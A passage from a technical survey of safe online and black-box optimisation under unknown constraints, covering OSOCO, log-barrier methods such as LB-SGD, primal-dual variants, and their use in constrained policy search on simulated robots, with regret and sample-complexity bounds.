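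They left open whether $\sqrt T$ regret is possible without further assumptions. Earlier work achieved this in the simpler case of a fixed linear loss, but only for a learner who knows a lower bound on the distance between the optimum and the boundary. Such a bound makes little sense when the losses change arbitrarily.

### Learning and optimising at the same time

SO-PGD does not use the 990,000 readings that follow its exploration stage. Updating the safety set with them would not be enough, because a learner who stays in one corner of the set may learn nothing about the direction in which the optimum lies. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) solves this with Optimistically Safe Online Convex Optimisation (OSOCO), an algorithm that, with high probability, achieves $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ regret with no violation.

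In the earlier example, the machine's temperature is $70 + sx$. Once readings have put $s$ between 1.4 and 1.6, settings up to 6.25 are certainly safe, and settings up to 7.14 could be. If high settings have lower losses, OSOCO first picks 7.14 and then scales it back to 6.25. The reading at 6.25 narrows the range of $s$. After $k$ such readings, the uncertainty is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, and so is the extra loss from scaling back. Over $T$ rounds this extra loss adds up to about $2\sqrt T$, or 2,000 for a million rounds, compared with 20,000 in the table. If settings near 0 have the lowest losses instead, the learner finds out little about $s$, but it has no extra loss because it doesn't need to scale back.

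In several dimensions, let $V = \lambda I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top$ collect the points played so far, with a small $\lambda > 0$ for stability, and let $\|x\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V^{-1} x}$. This norm is small in directions that the learner has often played. The optimistic and pessimistic sets consist of the points that satisfy, for every constraint $i$,

$$\hat a^i \cdot x - \phi\|x\|_{V^{-1}} \le b^i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat a^i \cdot x + \phi\|x\|_{V^{-1}} \le b^i$$

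respectively. Here $\phi$ is the confidence radius, which now includes the noise level, and the known safe point is the origin. With high probability the optimistic set contains the feasible set, while the pessimistic set, which is the safety set, lies inside it. Each round has three parts:

1. An online learning algorithm picks a point $\tilde x_t$ from the optimistic set.
2. OSOCO finds the largest $\gamma_t \le 1$ for which $\gamma_t\tilde x_t$ is in the pessimistic set, and plays $x_t = \gamma_t\tilde x_t$.
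3. The learner observes the whole loss function $f_t$ and one noisy reading of $Ax_t$.

Since $\tilde x_t$ is in the optimistic set, its fitted constraint value exceeds $b^i$ by at most $\phi\|\tilde x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$. It follows that

$$1-\gamma_t \ \le\ \frac{2\phi\,\|x_t\|_{V^{-1}}}{b_{\min}},$$

where $b_{\min}$ is the smallest slack at the origin. The cost of safety in a round is therefore at most proportional to the uncertainty at the point the learner actually plays, and playing that point reduces the uncertainty. A standard lemma bounds the sum of these norms by about $\sqrt{dT}$, and $\phi$ contributes another $\sqrt d$. This is why OSOCO needs no exploration stage. It is also why it scales $\tilde x_t$ back rather than moving to the nearest safe point, since scaling keeps the direction and so gives information about the right part of the boundary.

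The online algorithm competes with the best feasible point because that point always belongs to the optimistic set. To avoid constant restarts, OSOCO recomputes both sets only when the determinant of $V$ has doubled, which happens at most $2d\ln T$ times. For two dimensions and a million rounds, that is at most 55 times.

Subtracting a norm makes the optimistic set non-convex, so ordinary gradient descent is not enough, and the methods that give $\tilde O(d\sqrt T)$ regret do not run in polynomial time. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore also give a version that needs less computation. It enlarges the optimistic set slightly into a union of $2d$ convex sets, runs gradient descent on each, and picks one at random, with more weight on those with low past losses. This takes $2d$ projections per round and raises the bound to $\tilde O(d^{3/2}\sqrt T)$.

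The assumptions are stronger than those in the 2019 paper. The learner sees the entire loss function after each round, which it needs to evaluate points it did not play. It also knows $b$ and the constraint values at the safe point, so the safety margin is zero at that point and grows in proportion to the distance from it. Safe Frank-Wolfe has to estimate $b$, and its margin is positive everywhere.

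In simulations with 30 trials per setting, OSOCO had lower regret than SO-PGD and never violated the fixed constraints. A method that controls only the total violation had the lowest regret but substantial violations.

### Which constraints a safe learner can learn

The scaling argument depends on linearity. Sridharan and Yoo (2025), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, asked what could replace this argument for an arbitrary class $\mathcal F$ of possible constraint functions. At each round, their method keeps the functions that still fit the data. An action is in the optimistic set if at least one of these functions allows it, and in the pessimistic set $P_t$ if all of them do. The width $w_t(a)$ is the largest difference between the remaining functions' values at action $a$, so it measures how much an observation at $a$ could reveal.

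Suppose that an online learning algorithm recommends a distribution $\tilde p_t$ over optimistic actions. The learner has to replace it with a distribution $p$ over $P_t$. The complexity measure is

$$V_\kappa(t) = \inf_{p}\ \sup_{y}\ \Big\{ \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\,\ell(a,y) - \mathbb E_{a\sim\tilde p_t}\,\ell(a,y) - \kappa\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\,w_t(a) \Big\},$$

where $y$ determines the loss. The first two terms are the extra loss from playing safely, and the last is the information gained, at an exchange rate of $\kappa$. If $V_\kappa(t) \le 0$ in every round, then information always makes up for the extra loss.

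Their regret bound is the sum of the $V_\kappa(t)$, plus the regret of the online learning algorithm, plus $\kappa$ times a term for the difficulty of estimating the constraint, plus a term of order $\sqrt T$. The estimation term is

$$\inf_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha T + \frac{20\,\mathrm{Reg}\cdot\mathcal E(\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

$\mathrm{Reg}$ bounds the total squared error in predicting the constraint values. $\mathcal E(\alpha)$ is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the constraint values at earlier actions never determine the value at the next. For a linear constraint, both are about $d$, up to logarithms, so setting $\alpha = d/\sqrt T$ gives $d\sqrt T$. Scaling back keeps $V_\kappa(t)$ at or below zero for a $\kappa$ proportional to $1/b$, and with linear losses the regret is $\tilde O(d\sqrt T/b)$. Sridharan and Yoo reached this rate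 independently of Hutchinson and colleagues, at about the same time.

They also prove a partial converse. In a class of problems with a fixed loss, if the average of $V_\kappa(t)$ stays above zero in the long run for some $\kappa$, every algorithm that is safe with high probability has linear regret. The proof constructs a set of safe actions that excludes the best safe action. The learner can measure the actions in this set to any precision but can never certify an action outside it. The machine that overheats between dial positions 6 and 7 but has its optimum at 9 is in the same situation.

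A learner can also get stuck at its starting point when the constraint is linear. If the constraint is $a\cdot x \le 0$ with $a$ unknown, and the origin is the only point known to be safe, measurements there contain only noise. They reveal nothing about $a$, so the learner can never safely move. The constraint has no slack at the origin, and the convexity of the feasible set doesn't change that.

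For most constraint classes, the upper bound shows only that a suitable algorithm exists. Sridharan and Yoo give an explicit gradient-based method for linear losses with linear constraints and leave practical algorithms for other cases to future work.

### Changing and nonlinear constraints

Two other results from 2025 also allow no violation in any round, but they assume exact readings instead of noisy ones. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy, 2025) lets the constraint change between rounds by at most $\nu$ at any point. The learner sees the whole constraint function after each round. The paper's simplest algorithm solves the previous round's problem with the constraint tightened by $\nu$, so its solution stays feasible after the change. For strongly convex losses, its regret against each round's best feasible point is of order $\sqrt{(V_f + \nu T)\,T}$, where $V_f$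 is the total change in the losses. With fixed losses, a million rounds and $\nu = 0.0001$, this comes to 10,000. If $\nu$ does not shrink as $T$ grows, the bound is linear in $T$. When constraints can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation, and papers such as *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Supantha and Sinha, 2026) bound the violation instead.

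Hutchinson and Alizadeh (2025), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps*, handle a fixed convex constraint $g$ that may be nonlinear. The learner observes only the value $g(x_t)$ and a gradient $s_t$ at the point it plays. It takes a gradient step on the loss and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies

$$g(x_t) + s_t\cdot(x - x_t) + \rho \le 0,$$

a linear approximation of the constraint, tightened by $\rho$. (A final step keeps the point within a known ball.) Because $g$ is convex, this approximation never excludes a point with slack of at least $\rho$. Both the step length and $\rho$ are proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so the buffer is wide enough to absorb each loss step, and its total cost over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt T$. The result is $O(\sqrt T)$ regret with no violation in any round, provided that the starting point has slack of at least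 $\rho$ and the constraint is not too flat near its boundary.

In simulations of up to 20,000 rounds, the algorithm never violated the constraint. However, Hutchinson and Alizadeh set the bound on the loss gradients to $\sqrt2$, while the gradients of their test loss reach about 8.5 even at the centre of the box, so the runs do not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem also requires exact constraint values and gradients, because the buffer covers the loss step but not measurement error.

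## Log barriers and safe policy search

Most real limits are not linear. A machine's temperature may rise slowly at first and then steeply, and a robot's collision risk depends nonlinearly on its controller settings. Safe Frank-Wolfe cannot handle such constraints. It needs an estimate of the whole feasible set, and measurements near one point can provide that only if the constraints are linear. For example, $x - 1 \le 0$ and $2x^2 + x - 1 \le 0$ have the same value and slope at 0, but the first allows $x$ up to 1 and the second only up to 0.5. Methods that move to the nearest point of the feasible set, such as SO-PGD, have the same problem.

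Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour therefore turned to a method that needs only the value and slope of each constraint at the current iterate.

### The barrier and the step rule

Write $h_i(x) = -f_i(x)$ for the slack of constraint $i$. The method drops the constraints and minimises

$$B_\eta(x) = f(x) - \eta\sum_i \ln h_i(x), \qquad\text{with gradient}\qquad \nabla f(x) - \eta\sum_i \frac{\nabla h_i(x)}{h_i(x)}.$$

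The added term, the log barrier, grows without limit as the slack of any constraint goes to zero, so the minimum lies strictly inside the feasible set. Through the gradient, each constraint pushes the iterate away with a strength of $\eta$ divided by its slack. A smaller $\eta$ lets the minimum lie closer to the boundary.

The barrier alone doesn't make the method safe, because a long step could jump across the boundary. In the 2022 paper, Usmanova and colleagues prevent this with an adaptive step length. Their algorithm, LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), moves from $x_t$ to $x_t - \gamma_t g_t$, where $g_t$ is an estimate of $\nabla B_\eta(x_t)$ and

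$$\gamma_t = \min\left\{ \min_i \frac{\alpha_i}{2|\theta_i| + \sqrt{\alpha_i M_i}}\cdot\frac{1}{\|g_t\|},\ \ \frac{1}{M_B} \right\}, \qquad M_B = M_0 + 10\eta\sum_i\frac{M_i}{\alpha_i} + 8\eta\sum_i\frac{\theta_i^2}{\alpha_i^2}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a lower confidence bound on the slack of constraint $i$, $\theta_i$ is an upper bound on its slope along the step, and $M_i$ is its smoothness constant ($M_0$ is the constant for the loss). Over a distance $r$, a smooth constraint can rise by at most $r|\theta_i| + M_i r^2/2$. The first term in the minimum keeps this rise below $\alpha_i/2$, so no step uses more than half the slack. The second term stops the step from overshooting the minimum of the barrier function, whose curvature grows near the boundary.

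One example is minimising $-x$ subject to $x \le 1$, with exact readings, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting point of $x = 0$. The constraint is linear, so its smoothness constant is zero.

| Step | Slack | Slope of the barrier function | Limit from half the slack | Limit from $1/M_B$ | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
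| 3 | 0.25 | −0.6 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.203 | −0.508 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The slack approaches 0.1, where the gradients of the barrier and the loss cancel. The final loss is therefore 0.1 above its true minimum. Getting closer requires a smaller $\eta$, so in practice the algorithm lowers it in stages.

An earlier version of the rule used the Lipschitz constant $L$ and limited steps in every direction to a length of $\alpha_i/(2L)$. In the newer rule, the limit depends on the step's direction. With a slack of 0.01 and $L = M_i = 1$, the old limit is 0.005, while the new safety limit for a step parallel to the boundary is 0.1. The learner must still know an upper bound on each $M_i$ in advance.

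When only noisy values are available, LB-SGD estimates gradients from differences between measurements at $x_t$ and at random nearby points. It chooses the distance to these points by the same reasoning as the step length, so with high probability they are feasible too. This improves on the 2019 setting, where the measurement points could fall slightly outside the feasible set.

### Why noise hurts most near the boundary

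The gradient of the barrier function divides by the measured slack. Suppose $\eta = 0.1$ and the slack measurement is off by 0.01. This error changes the constraint's contribution to the gradient by about 0.001 when the slack is 1, and by about 0.1, a hundred times as much, when the slack is 0.1.

In general, a reading error of $\sigma$ at a slack of $\alpha$ produces an error of about $\eta\sigma/\alpha^2$. The iterates end up at a slack of order $\eta$, where the error is about $\sigma/\eta$. To find the minimum accurately, the algorithm needs this error to be at most about $\eta$, so the reading error has to be of order $\eta^2$. This requires averaging about $1/\eta^4$ readings at each step, which is 100 million for $\eta = 0.01$ with all constants set to 1.

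The total is this number times the number of steps. In two 2019 preprints, Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour proved the first such totals for noisy values. *Log Barriers for Safe Non-convex Black-box Optimization* covers a single smooth constraint and builds on an analysis by Hinder and Ye for exact gradients. *Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* extends the idea to several constraints that may have kinks. Its algorithm, ZeLoBa, replaces the constraints with their maximum and smooths it by averaging over a small ball. The smaller the ball, the more sharply the smoothed function can bend, which adds a factor of $1/\eta^2$ to the total.

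| Algorithm | Constraints | Problem | Measurements, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2019 preprint | one, smooth | non-convex | $d^3/\eta^7$ |
| ZeLoBa | several, non-smooth | non-convex | $d^3/\eta^9$ |
| LB-SGD | several, smooth | non-convex | $d^2/\varepsilon^7$ |
| LB-SGD | several, smooth | convex | $d^2/\varepsilon^6$ |
| LB-SGD | several, smooth | strongly convex | $d^2/\varepsilon^5$ |

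A strongly convex function curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. For LB-SGD, the three exponents reflect step counts of about $1/\varepsilon^3$, $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The method in the first preprint measured along each coordinate axis, and the bias of that gradient estimate can grow with $\sqrt d$, so the points had to be very close together. LB-SGD uses random directions, which avoid this growth, so its points can be further apart. The wider spacing makes differences easier to detect through the noise and removes one power of $d$. If noisy gradients are available, the factor $d^2$ disappears.

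For convex problems, LB-SGD is guaranteed to reach a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For non-convex problems, it is guaranteed only to find an approximate Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, where the gradient of the loss and the weighted gradients of the constraints nearly cancel. Such a point may be far from the global optimum.

These totals rest on a lower bound for the slack. Halving it at every step would be safe, but the algorithm would soon be stuck against the boundary. Usmanova and colleagues therefore assume that at every point near the boundary some direction leads away from all the nearby constraints at a rate of at least $l$. This holds automatically for convex problems with a safe start, since the direction back to the start works. It can fail in a narrow passage, where moving away from one wall means approaching the other. Under this assumption and with enough readings,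 the slack stays above $c\eta$, where

$$c = \frac12\left(\frac{l}{4L(2m+1)}\right)^m.$$

This constant shrinks quickly with the number of constraints. Since $l$ cannot exceed $L$, $c$ is at most 1/24 for one constraint and about $10^{-15}$ for eight, the number needed to define a four-dimensional box. The number of readings per step grows as $1/c^4$. The factor $d^2$ in the table applies when $m$ is fixed, but a box has $m = 2d$, so for boxes the proven bound is exponential in the dimension.

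### The price of safety

Usmanova and colleagues estimate how many extra measurements safety requires by comparing LB-SGD with the best practical methods for known constraints. For convex and strongly convex problems, methods by Bach and Perchet need $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ and $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ measurements, respectively. LB-SGD needs $1/\varepsilon^3$ times as many in both cases, or 1,000 times as many for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For non-convex problems the factor is $d/\varepsilon^3$, but part of it is due to LB-SGD's weaker feedback, because the method it is compared with can take two readings with the same noise.

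These figures are upper bounds. Only a proof that no safe algorithm can do better would show that safety itself requires this many measurements. In 2022 the group knew of no lower bound for safe convex optimisation with unknown constraints and noisy values. The general lower bound for known constraints, $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, is far below LB-SGD's total.

A later result shows that much of the inefficiency comes from the barrier, at least when there is only one constraint. Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint*, replaced the barrier with the Lagrangian $f(x) + \lambda g(x)$, where $g$ is the constraint function and the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is its weight. For the loss $\tfrac12(x-2)^2$ and the constraint $x \le 1$, the minimum of the Lagrangian is at $x = 2-\lambda$, which is feasible exactly when $\lambda \ge 1$. More generally, for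 a convex problem with one constraint, the multipliers that give a feasible minimum are all those above some threshold. The algorithm, SafePD, starts with a large $\lambda$ and lowers it in steps small enough to stay above the threshold. Between one minimum and the next, it moves only within a ball that the Lipschitz constant guarantees is safe.

SafePD never divides by the slack, so noise does less damage. With noisy gradients, its totals compare with LB-SGD's as follows:

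| Problem | LB-SGD | SafePD, one constraint | SafePD, several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $1/\varepsilon^5$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Convex | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $1/\varepsilon^5$ |
| Non-convex | $1/\varepsilon^7$ | $1/\varepsilon^6$ | $1/\varepsilon^7$ |

When there are several constraints, SafePD smooths their maximum, much as ZeLoBa does, and loses its advantage in the non-convex case. It also uses nested loops, which makes it harder to use online than LB-SGD, which runs a single sequence of steps.

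### Tests against SafeOpt and LineBO

In simulations on a laptop, Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and with LineBO, the line-by-line version by Kirschner and colleagues. The first problem had a quadratic loss with its optimum on the boundary of a box. The second had a loss shaped like an inverted bell curve inside an ellipsoid. These are average running times in seconds over ten runs:

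| Problem | Dimension | SafeOpt | LineBO | LB-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 2 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| Box | 3 | 114.4 | 17.8 | 0.9 |
| Box | 4 | 212.5 | 40.8 | 0.8 |
| Ellipsoid | 10 | not run | 298 | 2.2 |
| Ellipsoid | 20 | not run | 1,038 | 2.7 |

In three and four dimensions, the comparison used a faster heuristic version of SafeOpt. LB-SGD is much faster because each step is a short calculation that doesn't require fitting and searching a statistical model.

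In four dimensions, LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements than SafeOpt and LineBO on the box problem. On a non-convex test function, it outperformed SafeOpt and roughly matched LineBO. LineBO struggles when the optimum lies on the boundary. Near such an optimum, only a narrow range of directions is both safe and an improvement, and a random line rarely falls within that range, especially in high dimensions. When the group enlarged the ellipsoid so that the optimum lay well inside, LineBO worked efficiently again.

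The box runs used one or two measurements per step, with a noise level of 0.001. The theorem would require far more measurements, so the runs show how the algorithm performs in practice but do not test its guarantee.

### Policy search on simulated robots

A control policy is a rule that turns a robot's observations into actions. Policy search treats the numbers in that rule as the settings $x$, tries out the policy, and adjusts $x$.

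Usmanova and colleagues first tried this with ZeLoBa on a simulated unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled vehicle. The vehicle had to reach a target without hitting a round obstacle, using a policy with six parameters. ZeLoBa had no model of the dynamics, only noisy measurements of the loss and of the distance to the obstacle. In 20 trials of 3,500 measurements each, all starting from the same safe policy, the vehicle never hit the obstacle.

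However, the group set the Lipschitz constant to 40 "by trial", although the safety proof requires a valid bound before the first run. They also took seven measurements per step, while the condition in their safety lemma requires more than 100,000 for this problem, even without noise.

Larger problems usually take the form of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time $k$ an agent in state $s_k$ takes an action $a_k$, receives a reward $R$ and incurs costs $c^i$, and moves to a random next state. The task is

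$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k R(s_k,a_k)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c^i(s_k,a_k)\Big] \le b^i,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $b^i$ is the limit on cost $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ gives later steps less weight.

Safety means less here than in the temperature example. A policy is safe if its expected total cost is within the limit, so each policy the learner tries may still cause accidents. In one standard setup, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25. If each step in a harmful state costs 1, a policy that averages 20 such steps per episode is safe, even if some episodes contain 60. Setting the limit to zero would not solve this when costs cannot be negative, because no policy would have any slack and the log barrier would be undefined everywhere.

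In the 2022 paper, Usmanova and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They combined LB-SGD with LAMBDA, an existing method that learns a model of the environment from camera images and improves the policy inside that model. The policy had about 588,400 parameters. To get a safe starting policy, they first trained the robot on an easier task with a larger goal area, then switched to a smaller goal area. They did this for three robots, with five random seeds each.

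With LB-SGD, the robots stayed within the cost limit after the switch. LAMBDA's original optimiser, which adjusts a penalty for violations as it learns, had to learn a new penalty, and costs quickly rose above the limit. LB-SGD explored less, so its policies earned slightly less reward. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method, still violated the limit on every task after at least 10 million steps.

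The group lists the assumptions that fail in this experiment. LAMBDA's neural networks only approximate the true rewards and costs, so the estimates are biased and their errors may not be sub-Gaussian. The condition on directions away from the boundary also requires the cost to change at a rate of at least $l$ near the limit, which the group's first preprint states as a separate assumption. The group argues that the condition holds "by definition" because there is only one constraint, but having one constraint does not guarantee this rate of change.

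*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) addresses errors in the learned model. Its method, CERL, trains several neural networks on the same data and evaluates each policy using the network that predicts the highest cost. This applies the idea of the safety set to a few networks instead of all the parameter values consistent with the data. If all the networks have the same error, the true cost can still exceed the highest prediction.

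They tested CERL on three Safety Gym tasks with extra obstacles, using one type of robot and five seeds. Only CERL kept the estimated cost within the limit throughout training, while LAMBDA and CPO took about 1.5 million steps to bring it within the limit. CERL's final reward was slightly below LAMBDA's on one task. The authors believe that LB-SGD was crucial for safety, but CERL also differs from LAMBDA in how it estimates uncertainty, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. They acknowledge that LB-SGD's assumptions are hard to meet in practice and that many applications need safety in every state, which a limit on expected cost does not provide.

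### A guarantee for policy search

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved that LB-SGD can get close to the best policy, despite the non-convex problem, while every policy along the way satisfies the constraints with high probability. They write each constraint as $V_i(\theta) \ge 0$, where $\theta$ contains the policy's parameters and $V_i$ is an expected discounted total, and maximise

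$$V_0(\theta) + \eta\sum_{i=1}^m \log V_i(\theta),$$

where $V_0$ is the expected reward. The learner runs the current policy several times, cuts each run off after a fixed number of steps, and estimates all values and gradients from these runs. It needs no model of the environment and no simulator that can start from any chosen state.

The proof uses five assumptions:

1. The log-probabilities of the policy's actions have bounded first and second derivatives in $\theta$.
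2. The learner knows a starting policy with positive slack in every constraint.
3. Near the boundary, some direction leads away from all the nearby constraints, as in the 2022 paper.
4. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly changes in $\theta$ affect the action probabilities, is at least some $\mu_F > 0$. This keeps the policy random enough to explore.
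5. The policy class is rich enough to approximate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action, up to an error $\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}$.

The last two assumptions make global convergence possible. Together they bound the gap to the best reward by the size of the barrier gradient, so a point where the gradient nearly vanishes is nearly optimal. The method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with about $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples each, for a total of $\tilde O(\varepsilon^{-6})$ samples. The final policy's reward is within $\tilde O(\varepsilon) + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}})$ of the best. The general non-convex analysis would guarantee only a KKT point and would require on the order of $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples.

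The fourth and fifth assumptions can conflict. Ni and Kamgarpour show that softmax policies, the usual choice when there are finitely many actions, violate the fourth as they become deterministic. Restricting the parameters prevents this but may exclude the best policy.

The full sample bound also contains the constant factor $(1-\gamma)^{-10-12m}$, which is $10^{22}$ for one constraint ($m=1$) and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$.

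The best comparable policy-gradient method needs about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ samples but keeps only the average violation at zero, so safety here requires an estimated $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times as many samples. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether this increase comes from their algorithm and its analysis or from the safety requirement itself, and they list lower bounds as future work.

They also tested LB-SGD on a small grid world against two other methods, one of them a log-barrier method with a fixed step length. All three stayed safe, but the other two needed their step lengths tuned by hand, while LB-SGD calculated its own from the samples.
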